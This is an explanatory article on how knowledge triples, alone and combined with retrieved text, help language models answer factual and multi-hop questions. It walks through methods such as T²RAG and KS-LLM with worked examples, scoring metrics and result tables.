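# Knowledge Triples as a Grounding Step for Language Model Answers, Alone and Combined with Text

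## Triples, passages and how a language model uses them to answer

A knowledge triple is a fact written in three parts, a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Roma, filmed in, Mexico City). Databases stored facts this way long before there were large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers now also add triples to the text that a language model reads before it answers a question, hoping that the model will rely on them and make up less. They usually add ordinary prose on the same subject too. *KS-LLM* (Zheng, Che and colleagues, 2024) bases its question-answering method on the claim that triples give the relations between entities (people, places, works, organisations) while text gives detail and context, so a model does better with both than with either alone.

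### Answering from memory

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of documents, and much of what those documents state ends up in the weights. If a user asks in which city the director Alfonso Cuarón filmed *Roma*, and the prompt (the text the model receives) contains only that question, the answer has to come from the weights. Researchers call what a model can state in this way its parametric knowledge, because weights are also called parameters.

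Language models store many facts that they cannot always recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply the missing name when given the original text up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25–33% of them without "thinking", or working through intermediate steps first. Direction matters a good deal. For example, a model may correctly answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not produce directly. Writing out a few related triples before answering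 is one way to do such thinking. Training data probably favours Wikipedia, so coverage of obscure or recent matters is likely to be worse.

When recall fails, the model seldom leaves a blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Part of their explanation concerns the first stage of training, on raw text, and goes through a simpler problem, that of telling true statements from plausible false ones. They prove that

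err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of a model's output that is false and err_iiv is how often the same model, put to work as a classifier, mislabels statements in a half-and-half mix of true and false. V is the set of plausible true statements, E the set of plausible false ones, and δ a calibration term that Kalai and colleagues argue is small after this stage. For birthdays |V|/|E| nearly vanishes, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a birthday never occurred in the training data there is no pattern to classify by, so err_iiv can approach one half and the bound on err approaches 1. A related result is easier to picture: if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The bound does not condemn every possible system. One that always replied "I don't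 know" would make no errors, but it would also be useless as a model of language.

Later training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how human raters, whose preferences steer much of this later training, add to the pressure by often favouring confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Accuracy counts only right answers, so it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from admissions of ignorance.

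### Fetching outside text

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called a retriever searches a collection such as Wikipedia for material that looks relevant and adds it to the prompt alongside the question before the model answers. The material is usually passages of ordinary text, each about a paragraph long, but it can also be triples.

Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, date RAG to a 2020 paper from Meta AI and review 128 highly cited studies that followed. They describe RAG as adding a second store, which the model can consult on demand, to its parametric memory. This helps with outdated knowledge and invented facts but does not eliminate either. The reviewers used a RAG tool to extract data from the papers and checked its output against the original articles. They warn that such a tool can still make things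 up and that the passages it retrieves may lack the relevant fact.

### Triples, graphs and hops

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, maintains a format called RDF for publishing facts as data. Two of the sample triples in W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) are (Bob, is interested in, the Mona Lisa) and (the Mona Lisa, was created by, Leonardo da Vinci). Each triple points from its subject to its object. The painting is the object of the first triple and the subject of the second, so a program can get from Bob to Leonardo. A knowledge graph is a collection of triples linked by shared entities in this way. In a drawing of the graph, the entities are points and the relations are arrows between them. Many papers on question answering call the subject the "head" and the object the "tail".

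A question from Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, will serve as the standing example: "Which city is the movie awarded the 2018 Golden Lion filmed in?" The Golden Lion is the top prize of the Venice Film Festival, and La Biennale di Venezia's *Official Awards of the 75th Venice Film Festival* (2018) records that it went to *Roma*. Goundry (2019), in *Mexico City filming locations for Roma*, reports that the crew filmed on location in Mexico City. As triples:

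- (2018 Golden Lion, awarded to, Roma)
- (Roma, filmed in, Mexico City)

And as a passage:

> Alfonso Cuarón's *Roma* won the Golden Lion at the Venice Film Festival in September 2018. Cuarón shot the film, which follows a domestic servant in the early 1970s, on location in Mexico City over 108 days.

Each triple that a reader must follow is a hop, and the triples that lead from the question to its answer make up the answer path. This question needs two hops, which makes it a multi-hop question. Such questions are difficult for a retriever. This one never mentions *Roma*, so a search on its words will find pages about the prize but may miss a page about the film's locations if that page doesn't mention Venice. The system has to identify the film before it can search for the city.

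The number of hops depends on the graph as well as on the question. In the graph that Zhao and colleagues use, the path runs (Roma, filmPlace, Colonia Roma) and then (Colonia Roma, locatedIn, Mexico City), Colonia Roma being a neighbourhood of the city, so their version needs one hop more. They also point out that a path can end at the right answer for the wrong reason. Cuarón was born in Mexico City, so the same two triples lead to the correct reply when the question is where the director of *Roma* was born, though they have no bearing on it. The team had three people judge every candidate path and kept only those that all three accepted. (The purpose of their study is triple-text conflict, the case where the triples and the passages in one prompt support different answers.)

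A triple joins two things, but the fact that *Roma* won the 2018 Golden Lion involves three: a prize, a film and a year. The triple (Golden Lion, awarded to, Roma) is true but omits the year, and a similar triple is true for every other winner. According to W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), relations among more than two entities can only be expressed indirectly. The example above does this by treating the 2018 prize as a separate entity. RDF 1.2 also lets one triple describe another, for example by giving the date from which it holds.

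The same document defines an asserted triple as a claim that the relation holds. When a triple appears in a prompt, its form doesn't show whether anyone has checked that claim.

### Where a triple comes from and what it does

How much to trust a triple depends mostly on where it came from. A guessed triple is one the model writes from parametric knowledge after reading the question. The model may write (Roma, filmed in, Mexico City) or (Roma, filmed in, Rome), and nothing in the output shows which is correct. An extracted triple is one that a model or parser takes from a document. It inherits the document's mistakes, and misreading can add more. For example, in the sample passage, the extractor has to work out that "the film" in the second sentence means *Roma*. A looked-up triple comes from an existing knowledge graph such as Wikidata, a free graph that volunteers maintain. The fact may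 be missing or out of date, or the lookup may return the wrong entity, especially for a name like "Roma", which can mean the film, a neighbourhood or, in Italian, the city of Rome. Curated graphs guard against this by giving each entity an identifier (the Mona Lisa is Q12418 in Wikidata), whereas a guessed triple identifies entities only by name.

Some methods instead start by parsing the question into an open triple with a blank, as in (2018 Golden Lion, awarded to, ?). The triple is not a complete claim until later evidence fills the blank, so it cannot be false, though it may contain the wrong relation.

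A triple from any source can then be used in three ways. It can be a search key that helps a program find relevant text, evidence in the prompt for the model to read, or a reasoning step that the model writes on the way to its answer and that a person or another program can check. One triple may serve more than one of these purposes. For example, Zheng and colleagues have the model guess triples, use those triples to pick sentences out of a document, and then give the model both the triples and the sentences.

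| Origin | As a search key | As evidence in the prompt | As a written reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed (from the model's weights) | A program looks for sentences that resemble (Roma, filmed in, Mexico City) | The triple goes into the prompt, true or false | The model writes the triple before its answer; a check can follow |
| Extracted (from a document) | An awards page yields "Roma", and the next search uses that name | The triple stands beside the passage or replaces it | The model notes the triple as it reads, then turns to the next hop |
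| Looked up (from a curated graph) | The entity in the graph shows which article to fetch | The triples on the answer path go into the prompt | The model cites a triple from the graph for each hop |

### How researchers score the answers

Most of the experiments use short answers, scored by exact match (EM) and F1. EM is 1 if the model's answer is the same as a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Zheng and colleagues, like most others, normalise answers before comparing them, which usually means ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, and they accept any answer on a permitted list. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. It equals 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer. Researchers average both scores over all questions and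 normally report them out of 100.

With "Mexico City" as the only reference answer, four possible replies score as follows.

| Model's answer | P | R | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mexico city. | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Colonia Roma, Mexico City | 2/4 | 2/2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| New York City | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| CDMX | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong city scores 0.40 because it shares the word "City", while a common abbreviation for the right city scores zero. Small differences in either score are therefore somewhat suspect, particularly when one method produces tidier answers than another.

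Zhao and colleagues compute F1 over whole answers instead of words. A reply that named both Mexico City and Madrid would get P = 1/2 and R = 1, which again gives an F1 of 0.67, but for a different reason. The two kinds of F1 are not comparable across papers. Calderon and colleagues have a language model grade each reply instead of matching strings. Their grader has a separate label for answers that are correct at a different level of detail, which would probably apply to "Colonia Roma".

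### The question sets

Eight public sets of questions account for most of the evidence:

- TriviaQA has trivia questions on a wide range of topics, each with documents that should contain the answer; people have checked the documents in its "verified" part.
- WebQuestions has questions from the web on any subject, mostly simple ones.
- Natural Questions has real queries from Google's search logs.
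- HotpotQA has questions that people wrote so as to require facts from two Wikipedia articles.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA has comparisons and short chains of facts, such as which of two films came out first.
- MuSiQue has chains of two to four hops, such as a question that gives a film, *The Killing of a Sacred Deer*, and asks who ran the city that served as its location.
- WebQSP has questions from WebQuestions whose answers lie a hop or two away in a knowledge graph.
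- ComplexWebQuestions has longer questions that its makers built out of WebQSP's by adding hops and conditions.

The samples for 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue come from *EfficientRAG* (2024), a paper on retrieval for multi-hop questions. The MuSiQue sample has nearly the same structure as the Golden Lion question. In WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions, every answer is known to be in the graph, which favours looked-up triples more than ordinary questions would. All eight sets have been public since 2022 or earlier, so a recent model may have been trained on some of the questions and their answers.

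## Getting triples from a question

Papers on question answering often speak of extracting triples from a question, but they use the phrase for several different operations. Extraction ordinarily starts from a statement. *Zero- and Few-Shots Knowledge Graph Triplet Extraction with Large Language Models* (Papaluca, Krefl and colleagues, 2023) defines it as finding the relations that a sentence expresses, where the subject and the object are each a run of words from that sentence. From "Cuarón filmed *Roma* in Mexico City" an extractor can take (Roma, filmed in, Mexico City). It cannot take that triple from "Where did Cuarón film *Roma*?", which doesn't contain the words "Mexico City".

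What a question does contain is a gap and some assumptions. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, describe a question as a request for the missing part of a triple, which often rests on complete triples that the person asking takes for granted. "How many eyes does the sun have?" asks for a number and takes (sun, has property, eye) for granted. Facts taken for granted in this way are the question's presuppositions. The argument about extraction is then short:

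1. An extractor can only return names that are in its input.
2. A question that asks for a name normally doesn't contain that name.
3. So parsing a question yields its presuppositions and an open triple, with a blank where the answer belongs.
4. A complete triple that holds the answer must come from somewhere else: the model's weights, a document or a knowledge graph.

Yes/no questions and questions that list candidate answers ("Which came out first, A or B?") contain the words of the answer, but nothing in them shows which candidate is right.

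Here is what each operation does with "Which city is the movie awarded the 2018 Golden Lion filmed in?"

| Operation | What it draws on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The question | (2018 Golden Lion, awarded to, ?film), (?film, filmed in, ?city) |
| Guessing | The question and the weights | (2018 Golden Lion, awarded to, Roma), (Roma, filmed in, Mexico City), or perhaps (Roma, filmed in, Rome) |
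| Filling | The open triples and outside evidence | A search on the prize gives *Roma*; a search on *Roma* gives Mexico City |

In practice, parsing can easily turn into guessing, because the same language model usually does both. If the model has memorized the 2018 winner, it may fill the blank with "Roma", and the output will still look like a parse even though one of its triples is a guess.

### Filling a chain of blanks

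*Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (Su, Le and colleagues, 2023) separates parsing the question from filling in the blanks. A language model is given up to 25 worked examples and rewrites the question as a chain of triples with numbered blanks. For the running example, the chain would be (2018 Golden Lion, awarded to, #1); (#1, filmed in, #2); final answer: #2. The parts of a triple can be free text, such as "flag of the #1", or names from a graph. The model writes several chains for each question. A program discards malformed chains, such as those that skip from #1 to #3 or include a triple with no blank, and then picks one by comparing the remaining samples.

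Filling runs from left to right. A triple is ready once its subject and relation are known and only its object is blank. There are three sources:

- To use the graph, one program matches the subject to an entry in Wikidata and another picks the Wikidata relation whose label is closest to the wording in the triple. A query then returns the object.
- To use text, the model turns the triple into a simple question ("Which film won the 2018 Golden Lion?"), a retriever fetches ten paragraphs and the model answers from them.
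- The model fills any remaining blanks from its weights and makes any comparison the question calls for.

Su and colleagues search the graph and the text in either order and use the model's weights last, as the least reliable source. Because of the readiness rule, if the model had written the first hop the other way round, as (#1, won, 2018 Golden Lion), the blank would be in the subject, so neither search would run and the model would have to guess the film.

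With Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, EM depended heavily on the source:

| Sources, in order of use | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 46 | 24 | 42 |
| Text, weights | 62 | 39 | 57 |
| Graph, weights | 81 | 28 | 40 |
| Graph, text, weights | 82 | 39 | 54 |

Bamboogle has only 125 handwritten two-hop questions, so a gap of two or three points there amounts to a few questions. The graph probably won by so much on 2WikiMultiHopQA because that set's makers used a good deal of structured data. On the other two sets, text did at least as well without the graph. Su and colleagues kept only the two-hop questions from MuSiQue, which makes it easier than usual.

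Writing the chain helped even when the model filled it entirely from memory, since the same model scored lower when it answered directly (33 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 14 on MuSiQue). Parsing also helped the search. On MuSiQue, the top 20 paragraphs contained 77% of the relevant ones when the retriever searched hop by hop, compared with 64% when it searched once with the whole question.

The chain can still be wrong. Su and colleagues manually checked 50 errors on MuSiQue and attributed 13 to a faulty chain, 26 to retrieval and 11 to scoring that rejected correct answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, scoring accounted for 29 of the 37 errors, for example by rejecting "1" in place of "one".

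### Searching a store of triples

Wikidata doesn't cover everything, and Su and colleagues' text search works on whole paragraphs. T²RAG, presented in *Beyond Chunks and Graphs* (Gong, Tang and colleagues, 2025), takes its triples from the documents themselves. Before any question arrives, a language model extracts triples from every passage in the collection. A program joins the parts of each triple into a short phrase ("Roma filmed in Mexico City") and stores it as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. It also records which passage each triple came from. T²RAG doesn't link the triples into a graph, which avoids the expensive and error-prone work of deciding which names refer to the same thing.

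The model breaks the question into triples, and the program sorts them by the number of blanks. A triple with no blanks is "resolved", one with a single blank is "searchable", and one with two or more is "fuzzy". In the running example, (2018 Golden Lion, awarded to, ?film) is searchable and (?film, filmed in, ?city) is fuzzy. The program searches the store with the known parts of the searchable triple until it has matches from five different passages. The model reads the matching triples along with those passages and fills in the film as *Roma*. The fuzzy triple becomes (Roma, filmed in, ?city), which the program can search for in the next round. The loop ends when there are no blanks left, when a round produces nothing new to search for, or after three rounds. The model then answers from the triples alone.

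Gong and colleagues tested T²RAG on six sets of up to 1,000 questions each. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it averaged an EM of 51.7, against 46.7 for IRCoT, a method that alternates between writing a sentence of reasoning and searching. On MuSiQue, one of the six sets, the two scored about the same. With GPT-4o mini, T²RAG averaged an EM of 47.2, against 45.6 for HippoRAG2, though HippoRAG2 had a slightly higher F1. Unlike T²RAG, HippoRAG2 links its triples into a graph.

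The store of triples worked much better as an index than as a replacement for text. When Gong and colleagues removed the source passages and had the model fill the blanks from triples only, EM on MuSiQue fell from 33 to about 22. Limiting the system to a single round cut EM to 15, as expected for multi-hop questions. When they kept the open triples but matched them against whole passages instead of stored triples, EM on 2WikiMultiHopQA dropped from 59 to 19, partly because the system often failed to fill a blank and gave up early.

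Having no graph hurts on longer chains. T²RAG scored 48 to HippoRAG2's 44 on two-hop questions from MuSiQue, but 14 to HippoRAG2's 22 on four-hop questions. Gong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort 775 wrong answers on MuSiQue. The most common error, at 46%, was that the model filled a blank incorrectly even though the system had retrieved the right facts. The search missed the facts in 31%, and in 10% every triple was right but the final answer was wrong. Gemini attributed the other 13% to invention, although the paper's main text gives 2%.

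### Searching with triples that may be false

Su's and Gong's systems search with the known parts of a triple. Sengupta and Wang (2026), in *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?*, have the model guess the unknown parts first and search with the guess. They use Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is cheap to run but poor at breaking questions into steps. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question at once, with no reasoning.
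2. Given the question and its own answer, the model writes a chain of complete triples that would lead from one to the other.
3. A retriever uses each triple as a search key and fetches the five closest passages.
4. The model reads the question, its first answer, its triples and the passages, looks for mistakes, and answers again.

Zheng and colleagues' KS-LLM also searches with guessed triples, but only within a given document. A false triple can be a good search query because most of its words may still be right. If the model writes (Roma, filmed in, Rome), the search will probably return passages about *Roma*'s filming locations, which contain the correct answer.

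One of Sengupta and Wang's examples asks which conference Justin Bannan's college football team currently belongs to. The model guessed the Big Ten and explained the guess with two triples, (Justin Bannan, played for, Penn State) and (Penn State, member of, Big Ten). The search on Bannan found that he had played for Colorado. The search on Penn State, which has nothing to do with him, happened to return a passage about Colorado leaving the Big 12 for the Pac-12 in 2011. The model changed its answer to the Pac-12, which matches the answer key. Ordinary RAG, which searches with the question itself, had answered "Big 12" from the model's memory and was marked wrong, but the key dates from 2018 and Colorado moved back to the Big 12 in 2024.

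Sengupta and Wang tested 500 questions from each of 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The quick guesses averaged an EM of 14.1, compared with 17.3 for ordinary RAG and 20.2 for the full method. The second stage corrected 163 wrong answers and made 71 right answers wrong. When they hid the model's first answer and triples from it in the last step, the score fell to 14.4, below ordinary RAG. This suggests that searching with guessed triples doesn't find better passages than searching with the question. The gain seems to come from letting the model compare the passages with its guess and keep the guess if the passages are inconclusive.

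Sengupta and Wang's method fails when the model has no guess. Asked about an actor's 1940 film that it couldn't recall, the model wrote triples with a placeholder in place of the title. The search returned passages about a different film from 1940, and the model accepted that film. An open triple would also have a placeholder there, but this method searches only once, so no later round can fill it.

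The three methods' scores aren't comparable, since each team used different models and samples. All of these models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may need less help with parsing or recall.

### Questions that assume something false

Hu and colleagues collected questions whose presuppositions are false, such as "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" The parse contains one complete triple, (Zuckerberg, started, Google), and a blank for the date. T²RAG sorts triples only by counting their blanks, so it would treat this false triple as resolved and never search for it. A search for the date could easily return 1998, when other people founded Google. Neither T²RAG nor Su and colleagues' method has a step for rejecting the question. The latter has the model fill any blanks that remain after the searches, and T²RAG's last prompt asks for a concise answer with no explanation.

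More hops make the false part harder to spot. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) contains 700 questions of this kind. One asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's freestyle 125 kg class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. The first hop correctly leads to Rio in 2016, but no Iranian won that class there. An Iranian did win gold at 74 kg, so a system that fills the blank with the closest match will return a real champion from the right Games. All six models tested did poorly on the set.

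A model sometimes accepts a false premise in a question even though it rejects that premise when asked about it directly. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, and it answered yes. When asked whether tigers lay eggs, it correctly answered no. Presuppositions in a question can still mislead more recent models. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), the accuracy of the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B fell from 79% to 30% between the weakest and strongest of five levels of presupposition, even with a medium amount of reasoning.

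One remedy is to extract the question's presuppositions as triples and check them before answering. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a knowledge graph. A model rewrites the question as a relation between two entities, a retriever finds the closest triple in the graph, and a model judges whether that triple conflicts with the rewritten question. If it does, the program adds a note to the question saying it contains a false premise.

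Checking has a price, which Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, measured across several methods and model families. Almost everything that helped on questions with false presuppositions hurt on ordinary ones. They labelled 100 real questions that users had put to chatbots and found a false presupposition in only about 13, so they weighted the scores accordingly:

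expected score = 0.13 × score on false-presupposition questions + 0.87 × score on ordinary questions

On this measure, simply answering the question beat every method that looked for false presuppositions.

Fact-checking was the weak step. Wang and colleagues tested it separately from extraction by giving the checkers correct lists of presuppositions. On questions built from Wikidata triples, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 76% of the true ones. If those rates held for 1,000 everyday questions with one presupposition each, the checker would catch about 122 of the 130 false presuppositions and wrongly reject about 206 of the 870 true ones. On questions about cancer, it accepted only 31% of the true presuppositions. The models tend to reject whatever they can't confirm, but an unconfirmed triple needs different treatment from one that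 the evidence contradicts. Wang and colleagues add that false presuppositions may be more common in fields like medicine, which would make checking more useful there.

### Ambiguous names

Federico Fellini also made a film called *Roma*, in 1972, and shot it in Rome. The guessed triple (Roma, filmed in, Rome) is true of his film but not of the one in the example question. The question itself is unambiguous because it mentions the 2018 Golden Lion. But once a program has filled the first blank and searches for (Roma, filmed in, ?city), the search key no longer includes the prize. T²RAG compensates by showing the model the original question each time it fills a blank. A system that works from a curated graph could instead carry the film's identifier to the next hop.

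Su and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much such mix-ups matter. They replaced Wikidata with a small graph of only the triples needed for the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, so that simple name matching was enough. EM rose from 82 to 89. Wrongly matched names account for some of those seven points, and gaps in Wikidata may account for the rest.

A blank can also have more than one correct value. Gong and colleagues illustrate T²RAG with a question about the child of the performer of "Me and Bobby McGee". The system fills the blank with Roger Miller and then finds his son Dean, the answer in the key. But Janis Joplin had the famous hit with the song, and Kris Kristofferson, who co-wrote it, also recorded it. An open triple holds only one name, so the model's choice determines the rest of the chain.

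### The last or the largest

The question "Which film won the most recent Golden Lion?" has no natural form as a triple, because "most recent" depends on the whole list of winners. One solution is to put the superlative into the relation, as in one of Su and colleagues' examples, (Notre Dame, last time won national championship in football, ?). The model turns this triple into a question for the text search, which works if some passage states the answer explicitly. The approach doesn't suit a graph, because Wikidata is unlikely to have a relation with that meaning, and the program will pick whichever relation has the most similar label.

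The alternative is to collect the facts and then compare them. In an example from Gong and colleagues, the question is which of two films has the older director. T²RAG writes four open triples, for the two directors and their birth years, and leaves the comparison to the model in the final step. This is safe when the question lists the candidates. If the question asks for "the largest of all", the system needs every candidate, and if one is missing, the answer can be wrong even though every blank is filled. A question may also assume more candidates than exist, as in Hu and colleagues' example "What is the 50th largest province in China?"

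### Yes/no questions

Parsing "Did Cuarón film *Roma* in Mexico City?" yields a complete triple that contains the answer's content, (Roma, filmed in, Mexico City), which is unusual for a question. But the person asking doesn't assume that the triple is true. Hu and colleagues make the same point about "Does the sun have eyes?", which they don't count as a false-premise question. *The Promise of Premise* (2017), a paper on questions about images, shows the difference between what is assumed and what is asked within a single question. Someone who asks "Is the little girl moving?" assumes that the girl is little but not that she is moving.

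T²RAG doesn't check a triple that has no blanks. If the model parses the question about *Roma* into (Roma, filmed in, Mexico City), the program treats the triple as a resolved fact, runs no search for it and passes it to the last step as established. The answer will be yes whether or not the triple is true. The model can avoid this by writing (Roma, filmed in, ?) instead. The prompt asks for placeholders wherever an entity is unknown, but that instruction doesn't clearly apply here because the question names the city.

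Su and colleagues' filter happens to prevent the problem because it discards any triple without a blank. Their worked example asks whether two men came from the same country. The chain contains an open triple for each man's citizenship, and the model compares the two results at the end. Qin and colleagues keep the complete triple and look for a match in the graph. Many of their test questions are yes/no questions, such as whether a film in the *Lord of the Rings* series got an Oscar nomination for best director, and they label those with a false triple as having a false premise. By Hu and colleagues' definition, these questions have no false premise, and the right answer is "no".

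## Selecting evidence sentences with triples: the KS-LLM method

Zheng and colleagues designed KS-LLM because their models did badly when given a whole document. The method uses guessed triples to pick sentences out of the document. The researchers tested it on Vicuna 1.5 (13 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (13 billion and 7 billion), which are from 2023 and long out of date, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The experiment is still useful because they scored the triples alone, the sentences alone and the two together.

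### The three steps

The model begins by picking out the question's subject entity, the person, place or thing that the question is about. It then writes several triples that all start with that entity. For "What star sign is Jamie Lee Curtis?" these are (Jamie Lee Curtis, occupation, actress), (Jamie Lee Curtis, birthdate, November 22, 1958) and (Jamie Lee Curtis, notable work, Halloween). If Q is the question and LM the language model, the set of triples T is

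T = LM(Q) = {(h₁, r₁, t₁), …, (hₘ, rₘ, tₘ)}

where h, r and t stand for subject, relation and object. The document plays no part in this step, so these are guessed triples.

Next, BERT, an older and much smaller language model, turns the triples into an embedding q and each sentence sᵢ of the document into an embedding kᵢ:

q = BERT(T), kᵢ = BERT(sᵢ)

A program computes the Euclidean distance from q to every sentence, which is the ordinary straight-line distance:

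‖kᵢ − q‖ = √((kᵢ₁ − q₁)² + (kᵢ₂ − q₂)² + …)

KS-LLM keeps the two sentences whose embeddings are nearest to that of the triples. Suppose, for example, that embeddings had only two numbers and the triples were at (2, 1). Sentences at (2, 2), (4, 1) and (5, 5) would be at distances of 1, 2 and 5, so the method would keep the first two. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the distance is calculated the same way.

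Finally, the model writes its answer A from the question, the triples and the selected sentences S:

A = LM(Q, T, S)

For the question about Jamie Lee Curtis, the program selects a sentence that gives her birthday and another that gives the dates of Scorpio. The question contains no date, but one of the guessed triples does, which probably helps the program find the sentence about Scorpio. This is the best case for the method, because the model answered "Sagittarius" both from memory and when given the whole document, but answered "Scorpio" once it had the right sentence.

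KS-LLM's design has two limitations. It gives the whole set of triples one embedding, so the search key combines everything the model wrote about the subject, including facts irrelevant to the question. Also, every triple starts from the same entity, so the triples can't form a chain. For the earlier Golden Lion question, the model might write (2018 Golden Lion, awarded to, Roma), but the filming location belongs in a triple that starts with *Roma*, and KS-LLM has no second round in which to write one.

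### The Babe Ruth example

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the method with a question from TriviaQA: "For which team did Babe Ruth blast his last Major League home run?" The answer is the Boston Braves. Vicuna output "Babe Ruth" when given only the question. With the document, it output "Philadelphia Athletics", a team Ruth never played for, and it gave the same answer when prompted to reason step by step. With KS-LLM, it gave the correct answer.

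The model wrote five triples, all with the relation "played for":

| Object of the triple | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| Boston Red Sox | Yes, 1914–1919 |
| New York Yankees | Yes, 1920–1934 |
| Baltimore Orioles | Yes, but this was a minor-league club, so it cannot be the answer |
| St. Louis Browns | No |
| Boston Braves | Yes, 1935 |

The list contains the answer, but nothing in it shows which of the five is right. The triples have no dates and don't mention home runs. A model choosing from them alone would need to remember the order of Ruth's career.

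The two selected sentences supply the missing date. One describes a game in Pittsburgh on May 25, 1935, in which Ruth hit three home runs, but it refers to his side only as "the team". The other places Ruth with the Boston Braves in 1935. The shared year connects the home runs to the Braves, who appear in the list of triples.

Neither sentence mentions that these were Ruth's last home runs, so the model had to get from its training that 1935 was his final season or infer it from his age. It's also unclear how much the triples contributed once the program had found the sentences, since the second sentence already names the Braves. Zheng and colleagues don't report what Vicuna answered from the two sentences without the triples, which would show whether the triples helped on this question.

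### Where the documents came from

The three question sets in the experiment supplied very different kinds of evidence. TriviaQA supplied real documents. In *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) took questions from 14 trivia websites, ran each one through Bing and kept pages from the top ten results, along with Wikipedia articles on the entities in the question. They then discarded every document that didn't contain the answer as a string of text, but a document that does contain it may still not answer the question. For example, one question is about the wartime campaign that inspired *The Guns of Navarone*, and a page on the film can contain the title without mentioning the campaign. A person who tried to answer from the documents succeeded on 75–80% of the questions. KS-LLM's tests use this "verified" part, so a careful human reader would get nearly all of the test questions right.

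WebQuestions and Natural Questions have no such documents, so Zheng and colleagues had Vicuna 13B write one for each question. The idea comes from *Generate rather than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter and colleagues, 2022). In this method, a model is prompted to write a background document that would help to answer a question, then prompted again to answer from that document. This raised the EM of a large model, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, from 18.6 to 24.6 on WebQuestions and from 20.9 to 28.0 on Natural Questions, without any outside text. The method probably works because writing a passage resembles what the model did in training, so it brings out knowledge that a direct question does not.

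Yu and colleagues generated documents with models of about 150 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and only the largest beat a system that retrieved documents from Wikipedia. Vicuna 13B is far closer in size to the 6.7-billion-parameter model than to the largest. Even InstructGPT made up facts. Its document on the first episode of *Stranger Things* said a monster killed Will Byers, and the answer that followed was Will Byers, who survives. In a manual check of 100 Natural Questions, 12 answers were wrong because none of the generated documents contained the right answer, and invented facts accounted for 8 of those.

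On these two sets, KS-LLM with Vicuna uses no outside knowledge, because Vicuna writes both the triples and the document and then uses them to answer. If it wrongly writes in a triple that Will Byers dies, it can repeat the error in the document, and the program will pick the sentence with the error because it matches the triple. The final prompt would then appear to contain two pieces of evidence that agree. Models may also be biased towards context that they generated themselves, which a later section covers. When Llama 2 answers instead, the document comes from a different but closely related model, since Vicuna 1.5 is Llama 2 with further training on conversations.

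### The results

The table gives EM for all three models on TriviaQA and for Vicuna on the other two datasets. In every row, the model's input also includes the question.

| What the model reads | TriviaQA, Vicuna 13B | TriviaQA, Llama 2 13B | TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B | WebQuestions, Vicuna 13B | Natural Questions, Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 51.45 | 62.07 | 51.03 | 17.91 | 14.93 |
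| The document (first 300 tokens on TriviaQA) | 52.69 | 56.97 | 49.24 | 18.31 | 17.04 |
| Two sentences closest to the question | 52.10 | 62.76 | 49.66 | 20.47 | 15.07 |
| Triples | 52.28 | 53.66 | 40.59 | 21.79 | 15.40 |
| Two sentences closest to the triples | 51.59 | 57.79 | 44.55 | 20.23 | 15.62 |
| Triples and those two sentences (KS-LLM) | 58.48 | 55.72 | 44.14 | 21.85 | 17.59 |

(A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word.)

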